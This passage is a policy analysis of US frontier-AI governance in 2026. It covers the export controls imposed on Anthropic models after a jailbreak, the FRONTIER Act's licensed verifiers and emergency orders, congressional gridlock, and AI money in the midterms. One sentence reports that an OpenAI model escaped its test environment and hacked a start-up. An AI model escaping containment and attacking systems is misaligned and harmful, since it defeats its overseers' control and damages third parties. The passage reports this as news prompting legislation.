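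CSIS doubts that the order will change much, because five major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought instead that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger argument, because the government would still set the standard for a frontier model and help decide who saw one first. Both are reasonable readings of the text, but events later in June gave more support to Cooksey's.

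### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, his administration sent Anthropic a letter imposing a licensing requirement under a different law. The letter arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

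The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly told Bessent about one that worked on Fable 5. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

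*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out what each side claimed. Sacks said that the jailbreak let people operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to protect anyone. Outsiders could not check, because the government did not publish its evidence.

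The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The public saw the text only because Bloomberg published it four days later. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

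That reason does not match the order's scope. The rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this unprecedented.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model stays on the company's servers. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by asking it enough questions.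 Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unpersuasive because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules exclude finished programs from this kind of control.

A year earlier, in May 2025, the Trump administration had rescinded a better tool, Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, saying that it stifled innovation. The rule would have created an export category for the weights of advanced models. It would not have settled the question of remote access either, but it would have given companies a published definition to plan around.

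In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain the legal basis and say whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June.

Officials first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models. Security experts thought this standard might be impossible to meet, and officials later settled for much less. On 26 June the department let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak by then. It also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government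 and cooperate on procedures for future models, according to the German broadcaster DW. Lutnick kept the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* points out.

OpenAI accepted limits without receiving any such letter. It had not planned to restrict its GPT-5.6 models, but the White House asked it to, and on 26 June it released them only to a small group of government-vetted organisations. In a leaked memo, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this was not the company's preferred method and that he hoped for a more "sustainable" one. The order signed that month made such cooperation voluntary. But two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models offline, OpenAI had reason to fear the consequences of declining.

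### Whether refusing general rules produced secret ones

On 26 May, while the order was still on hold, Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned that without a settled process, the White House would improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared, and would probably overreach. The letter to Anthropic arrived 17 days later. Dean Ball, who wrote most of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that its approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", even from the administration itself.

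Ball does not fit easily on either side of the argument about licensing. He had worked for a president hostile to regulation, but had also proposed, with Frazier, a period in which the government could examine new models before release. He objected to officials exercising the power of a licensing agency without publishing any rules. Sacks and others in the industry feared that a written, voluntary process would become compulsory. The government used export law to impose compulsion before that process existed.

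The prediction was good, but it does not prove that the missing rules caused the intervention. Trump had signed the order by 12 June, and agencies had until 1 August to design the review. Even a finished review would not have covered the dispute, because the review concerned access before release and Anthropic had already released Fable 5. The order also left open what should happen when a model proves too dangerous. Officials who wanted Fable 5 withdrawn had no rule on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawal, who should judge the evidence or how a company could appeal.

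Politics may also have influenced the export controls. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls. The government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with similar abilities. A statute would not have ended the dispute, but it could have forced officials to show that the model met a stated test. The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the episode was not purely a vendetta, since OpenAI was not in the same dispute.

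The government would probably have intervened once officials believed Fable 5 was dangerous, whatever rules existed. The lack of rules had more influence on how it intervened, which was by secret letter, against one company and on doubtful legal authority. This outcome was bad both for people who wanted strict safety rules and for people who wanted none. Days earlier, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Such a law would have been much stricter than the voluntary review Trump postponed in May, but more predictable for developers than the June intervention.

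### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration published no rules after the June episode. In late September Trump met the heads of leading technology companies and said six of them had signed a "constitution" with him that set standards for policing their own technology. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* calls it a voluntary accord.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They will consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and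 operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. The group has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, as risk models did in finance, and plans to consider what Congress might do. He has said that "the risk of not being first is high". That argument would justify almost any reduction in safety testing that saved time, so it matters a great deal how he weighs it against the risks his group is meant to study.

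Trump's own statements give Clayton little guidance. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. He has also said that he does not mind guardrails as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Together, these remarks could mean that Trump accepts light, voluntary measures and rejects anything binding, but the export controls were binding and about as heavy as a measure on a single company can be.

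### Do governments respond by default?

After Biden signed his executive order on AI in 2023, some optimists argued that governments would deal with its dangers without much prompting. They reasoned that people plan ahead, take expert advice and don't want a catastrophe. They also expected AI to improve gradually, so the public would see the dangers in weaker models before the strongest ones arrived, and rules would tighten and broaden as the risk became clearer. They concluded that advocates should worry less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be good.

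The White House's record since then gives this argument mixed support. Trump revoked Biden's order, one of the argument's main pieces of evidence, while models were improving quickly. Compulsory reporting gave way to voluntary testing, then to a voluntary review and a sudden shutdown, and then to a promise of self-policing, so federal rules did not become steadily stricter. The rules were weaker in 2025 than in 2024, and the change of president explains this much better than visible danger does.

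On the other hand, Mythos changed the behaviour of an administration that had seemed to want to do nothing. In February 2025 Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety" at a summit in Paris. Sixteen months later Trump signed an order for the government to examine frontier models before release. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* concludes that sufficiently capable models force governments to respond, and that the models' capabilities mattered more than the industry's access to the president. It also cites Ted Cruz, the senator behind the moratorium on state laws, who began urging Congress to deal with catastrophic risk.

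Trump reversed his decision on the order twice in a fortnight, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for it. The German Marshall Fund attributes the decision to the approaching midterm elections as well as Mythos, since far more voters viewed AI negatively than positively. With a different electoral calendar, Trump might have left the order unsigned for much longer. Transformer itself concedes that he could change his mind again, and that the order may prove too weak or too strict.

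The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that even a president who dislikes regulation will probably act when officials can verify that a model threatens banks and government networks. His response may be nearly useless, which is roughly CSIS's criticism of the June order, or clumsy and excessive, as the export controls were. The optimists of 2023 generally allowed for bad regulation, but were less prepared for a government that would switch between weak and excessive measures within ten days.

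The danger of cyberattacks is also unusually easy to demonstrate. An expert can show an official an exploit in an afternoon, and the official can confirm that it works. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is much harder to demonstrate safely, and if a model behaves well only during testing, the danger may not be visible until it causes an accident.

In one such accident, in July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment and hacked a technology start-up, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). That week Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. A visible failure had again produced a quick response, this one bipartisan, but passing a bill is much harder than introducing one.

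## The FRONTIER Act and gridlock in Congress

In the same week as the AI Kill Switch Act, two other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a much broader bill on frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the largest developers to hire licensed outsiders to judge their safety measures. Their bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, a power that none of the three state laws grants. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, but it had not passed the House by December 2026.

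### From one draft to many bills

Obernolte and Trahan began with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft they released for comment on 4 June. It covered frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would have barred states for three years from regulating AI model development. The main federal duties would have expired at the same time unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

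In an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said she would accept preemption only alongside "the strongest possible federal standard", and regarded preemption without one as a moratorium. The three-year limit was meant to make Congress come back and check whether the law worked.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill on so many subjects would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills and put the frontier safety rules in a separate one, the FRONTIER Act.

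Over the summer, the House Science Committee unanimously approved its part of the legislation, which would give CAISI, the federal testing centre, a basis in statute, but it left the level of funding to be settled later. Congress had given the centre up to $10 million for 2026. The bill authorised $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

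The FRONTIER Act moved more slowly. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action. That month Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills not enacted by then lapse and must be reintroduced.

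### What developers would have to do

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Which companies | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
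| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

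Much of this resembles the state laws. The safety framework covers nearly the same subjects as SB 53's, and the yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether a company has followed its own plan. But the bill defines an incident more broadly than SB 53 does. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. This would make it harder for a company to satisfy the law with an undemanding framework. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for the three tiers but not lower them.

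The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. A company that barely qualified for the top tier would have about $1.7 billion in annual revenue, so a violation that lasted all year could cost it more than a fifth of that revenue.

### Licensed verifiers

The most original part of the bill is the independent verification organisation, a private body that the Commerce Department would license to examine the largest developers.

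1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that describes its tests and how it will keep them up to date. It must also show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. Each very large developer hires a licensed organisation and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the developer on whether the company's precautions are adequate, and recommends corrections.
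4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about them. The verifier then has seven days to judge that response.
5. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the model to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

Unlike the yearly auditors, these verifiers would judge the plan itself. They would consider its precautions adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is.

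That standard is hard to apply. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and some chance of causing a disaster that costs $50 trillion. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 400 the expected loss is $125 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a new kind of technology, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions.

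The developer also chooses and presumably pays its verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the department would write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved inadequately protected. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because a licensed verifier would be immune from claims over a catastrophe unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury.

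It is also unclear whether a developer would have to make the recommended corrections. In June a Trahan aide said the formal bill would require companies to do exactly what their verifiers thought necessary, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. The July text penalises a company that does not respond to the recommendations, but sets no penalty for one that responds and then refuses to follow them. It tells the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules may close the gap.

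Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model, presents it as an answer to the pacing problem. Congress would set the goal, and competing verifiers would improve their methods as the technology changed. The department could withdraw a licence if new technology made a verifier's methods obsolete. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, adds that industry specialists have more capacity than the government, which is probably right given how small CAISI is.

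Somebody in government would still have to recognise a poor verifier. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does too little about this. The July text creates the under secretary's post in a definition and provides no budget beyond a fee to cover the cost of registration. Fathom's separate complaint is that the government needs ways to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

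### Emergency orders and state laws

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

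These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If such a procedure had existed when the government acted against Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a hearing within weeks. But the limit would apply only if officials cited that risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could use export law again for the same stated reason. Courts also could not normally review a provisional order, so a company might lose 45 days of sales before a judge saw the evidence.

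In return for these federal powers, the Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, though California might argue that SB 53 is no longer new. States would keep their laws on child safety and on how businesses use AI.

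The July clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, which covered AI model development in general, but it has no expiry date. It would also take effect immediately, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, so SB 53 could lapse months before its federal replacement applied.

Read literally, the clause would still let a state require reasonable care or ban dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done. Companies would almost certainly argue in court that such a law conflicts with the federal system.

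### Why the bill stalled

Some of the delay was ordinary. Obernolte called the committee process "frustratingly slow", but a contested bill introduced in late July of an election year had little chance of becoming law by December. Even the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which almost nobody in Congress opposed, took eleven months from first introduction to the president's signature.

Electoral rivalry added to the delay. In June, Transformer reported that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterm elections and would strongly oppose the draft. Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda. Ted Lieu, who had led the bipartisan House task force with Obernolte, and other leaders of a Democratic commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

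This looks like the credit-denying behaviour that the polarisation claim predicts. Yet Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with a Republican seven weeks later, so he was evidently willing to share credit on some bills. Saxena reports that in September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. They may have been campaigning, since they could expect Johnson to refuse, but a party that only wanted to stop AI legislation would not have needed to ask.

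Republican leaders also had doubts about the draft, and some senior Republicans thought its preemption clause was too narrow. The White House had already resisted frontier rules written by its own party. In a February letter, it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican Doug Fiefia's transparency bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Rivalry with Democrats cannot explain that letter, but either deregulatory sentiment or a wish to keep states from regulating AI can.

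Two groups that campaign for AI safety, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, opposed the draft, even though Transformer called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. Brad Carson, ARI's president, argued that state lawmakers had protected people while Congress stalled, and that restricting them would be a "generational mistake", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also objected, as did 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. The July version softened some of this opposition, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is still lukewarm.

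Anton Leicht took the opposite view, arguing that the government needs time to build the institutions that would oversee frontier models, and that waiting for a better bill would use up some of that time. His argument is strong if very dangerous models are a year or two away, but ARI's is strong if Congress rarely revisits a subject after legislating, because a ceiling set in 2026 could then hold the states back long after it had become too low. The June draft's expiry date sensibly addressed ARI's worry, so it is odd that the sponsors left it out in July.

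Preemption was probably the hardest of these obstacles to remove. Election rivalry would fade after November, and committees would eventually finish their work. But any change to the preemption clause that pleased ARI was likely to displease Republicans who already found the clause too weak.

### Trahan's rewrite

After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan began to rework the bill and considered advancing it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal rule. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

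The first change turns the federal rule from a ceiling into a floor. Illinois could keep its audits, and California could go further than Congress. This answers the safety groups' main objection, but it removes much of what Obernolte wanted. "You don't want to have 50 different state requirements for every single product," he says in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*. With a federal floor, a company could still face 50 different sets of stricter rules.

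The election also gave Republicans who want a ceiling good reason to settle before January, and left Democrats with little reason to accept one a few weeks before they take over. But Democrats will still need Republican votes next year, and a bill with only a floor will attract fewer of them.

### Theories of gridlock

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers a way to work out whose votes will matter. His theory leaves out parties and arranges legislators along a line, which here would run from those who want the most AI regulation to those who want the least. A bill for stricter rules gathers votes from the first end, and it needs the 60th senator along the line to overcome a filibuster and the 67th to survive a veto. A bill for looser rules gathers votes from the other end and needs the 60th senator from there.

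Krehbiel calls these senators pivots. Each votes for a bill only if they prefer it to current law. A policy that lies between the pivots is therefore stuck, because moving it in either direction would lose one pivot's vote. As the parties move apart, the pivots usually do too, so more policies get stuck. Gridlock can happen even if nobody hates the other party or votes in bad faith.

The theory may also explain why preemption matters so much to Republicans. A senator who dislikes AI rules may still prefer one federal law to three state ones. Trahan's rewrite would add a federal law to the state laws, which for that senator is worse than passing no bill.

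In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew had already cast doubt on the simpler explanation that little gets done when one party holds Congress and the other the presidency. He counted major laws from 1947 to 1990 and found about 12 per two-year Congress under divided government, against about 13 when one party controlled both. Krehbiel's theory fits this finding well, because even a united government usually needs some opposition votes.

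Sarah Binder replied that Mayhew had counted the laws Congress passed but not the problems it left unaddressed. In *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock* (1999), Binder found that gridlock was more common when government was divided, when the House and Senate disagreed, and when they had fewer moderates. If Binder is right, a few AI laws in 2027 would not show that Congress was keeping up, because the number of AI problems awaiting a decision is also growing.

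Curry and Lee found that majority parties usually succeed by giving up the contentious parts of their plans, which is more encouraging for the FRONTIER Act. Its contentious part is preemption, but dropping that entirely would have the same effect as Trahan's floor, because the stricter state laws would stay in force. A compromise would more likely be a ceiling that expires or covers only a few named duties.

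None of these theories fully accounts for 2026. Nobody filibustered or vetoed the FRONTIER Act, because it never reached a floor vote. Krehbiel's theory leaves out the party leaders and committee chairs who decide which bills get that far. Pivots are more useful for thinking about 2027, when the new leaders are likely to allow a vote on some frontier bill.

### The votes in January 2027

By 1 December Democrats had won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats. The table assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat supports the bill.

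| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

The House figure may shift slightly. The count of 259 to 173 leaves three seats unassigned, and Vedomosti gave the Democrats 258 a week earlier. Depending on the final count, a House override would need 28 to 32 Republican votes. Absences would lower that number, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of those voting.

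Mathur's survey of congressional attitudes gives a rough idea of whether those Republicans exist. Just under 15 per cent of Republicans were generally critical of AI. If that share holds in the new Congress, it would amount to about six senators, enough to end a filibuster but not to override a veto. Just over 30 per cent were either critical or mixed, which would be about 13 senators and 52 representatives, so an override would need nearly all of those senators. Even Republicans who are critical of AI may be unwilling to vote against a president of their own party.

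It is also optimistic to assume that Democrats will unite. They disagree about licensing, liability and taxes on AI companies, according to National Law Review. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a separate bill to let people sue developers for harm caused by their systems. Adding any of these measures may please some Democrats but make it harder to win the support of a fourth Republican senator.

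Much therefore depends on whether Trump would sign a bill. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says he has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. But he has changed his mind about AI before, and Obernolte, whom Trump has repeatedly endorsed, was "cautiously optimistic" in July about getting something signed by the end of the year. A bill needs four Republican senators if Trump signs it, but 11 senators and about 31 representatives if he doesn't, so his opposition is a much bigger obstacle than the filibuster.

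A bill that only overrode state AI laws would need 16 Democratic votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, even if all 44 Republicans supported it.

### Measures that crossed party lines

Besides addressing harm to identifiable victims, the TAKE IT DOWN Act had other advantages that the FRONTIER Act lacks. Trump supported it and Melania Trump campaigned for it, so Congress did not have to plan for a veto. Large platforms such as Meta also backed it. It left state laws on intimate images in place, so its sponsors avoided the kind of dispute over state laws that has occupied Obernolte and Trahan. Even so, it needed a second attempt, because the Senate first passed it in December 2024 and the House did not vote before that Congress ended.

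Limits on chip exports are a harder test, because they would cost a powerful company money and go against a decision by the president. Nvidia is the leading maker of the advanced chips that developers use to train frontier models. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records in November 2026 showing that officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by May.

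A scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset then strengthened the case for limits. Speaker Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and also ban remote access to them.

Congress had not settled the final text at the start of December, so the chip provisions are evidence of agreement between the parties but not yet law. Still, neither polarisation nor deregulatory sentiment, the usual explanations of gridlock, easily accounts for them. The parties are as polarised as they were over the FRONTIER Act, and many Republicans are willing to burden a very large American company. Fear of China is often an argument against rules for AI developers, but it is the main argument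 for rules on chip sales. These Republicans, at least, set aside their presumption against regulation when they see a threat to national security.

Other subjects have also drawn support from both parties. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy permitting bill that would protect electricity customers from costs linked to data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). National Law Review gives legislation on children's online safety and chip exports the best chances in the next Congress.

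In most of these cases the parties already agreed on the harm, whether it was a fake nude image, a chip sale to China or a higher electricity bill. The FRONTIER Act mostly addresses harms that are still only predicted, although the model that escaped from OpenAI in July has made them easier to imagine. The unanimous committee vote on CAISI shows that the parties can also agree to prepare for a predicted harm, at least while they put off deciding how much to spend.

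Including the chip provisions in the defence bill also makes them harder to veto, because a president who objects to a single clause has to veto the whole bill. Trump did so in December 2020, over unrelated clauses, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Congress could also attach the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties to the defence bill, but this may not succeed, since supporters of preemption failed to get it into must-pass legislation in 2025.

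## Voters and AI money in the 2026 midterm elections

A few Republican senators may decide whether Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, and they will be thinking about the voters who removed many of their colleagues in November 2026. AI policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In 2026, Democrats campaigned against the AI industry, and two rival groups backed by AI money tried to influence who would regulate it.

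### What voters in each party want

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast" and 8 per cent "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About 8 in 10, including most people in both parties, thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

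Few Americans think the government has done too much to regulate AI. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 8 per cent said it had done too much and 65 per cent said too little, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*. Even among people who expected AI's impact to be very positive, 43 per cent said too little and 53 per cent said about the right amount, which leaves at most 4 per cent who said too much.

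The parties differ more on how much to do about AI than on whether to worry about it. The table adds two more surveys of adults. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports the first, which Pew Research Center conducted in June 2025. The researchers who surveyed 1,000 people in August 2026 for the second present it in TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*.

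| Date | View | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| 2026 (Annenberg) | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% |
| August 2026 | Opposed to a data centre in their community | 76% | 52% |
| October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% |

A 25-point gap is large, but about half of Republican voters still side with most Democrats. Republicans in Congress are much further from that position, since Mathur rated most of them as generally positive about AI. The measures are not strictly comparable, but the parties seem considerably more polarised on AI in Congress than among the public.

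Agreement also weakens over who should regulate AI. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a rapid advance meant to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, while 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. In Annenberg's survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead. A promise to regulate AI therefore pleases most voters, but a bill that settles the preemption dispute will disappoint many of them.

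Voters can want AI rules without trusting the government to write good ones. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44 per cent of adults trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 47 per cent had little or no trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports a reversal by February 2026, with Democrats now more sceptical than Republicans on this point. The most likely reason is that Republicans were running the government. Democrats who expect Trump's officials to regulate AI badly can still want a stricter law.

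### Whether the gap is growing

The parties looked closer together in July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Overall, 56 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI, and 14 per cent did not.

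Comparing this with the 2026 polls suggests that a gap has opened, although the questions are different. It is easier to agree that AI might one day be dangerous than that the government has done too little about it.

Pew's question about concern and excitement is better evidence of a trend because Pew has asked it repeatedly. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel mainly concerned, but by June 2025 the difference had disappeared. In the newer polls on pace and regulation, Democrats are more worried than Republicans. The parties may therefore have changed places, with each more worried when its opponents hold the White House.

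The latest polls suggest a growing gap between the parties' voters, though it is probably recent and partly due to Trump. In the October poll, 67 per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. If part of the gap is a reaction to him, it could shrink or even reverse under a Democratic president. Such changeable support would be a poor basis for a lasting law, since each party's voters would want strict rules mainly when the other party was enforcing them.

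### Two networks of AI money

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates. The AI industry financed two rival networks of super PACs, each with separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light national rules that override state laws. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, it was modelled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 punishing candidates who favoured strict rules and rewarding friendly ones in both parties. A few months later, two former members of Congress founded Public First: the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, who also leads the safety group ARI. Public First wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal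 ones replace them.

The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic, with about half the total |
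| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |

Sledge reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, because a group that can pay for its other work with Anthropic's money has more left for campaigns. HR NEWS (2026) points out that both networks represent parts of the AI industry with commercial interests. Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules and also find them easier to comply with than a smaller competitor would.

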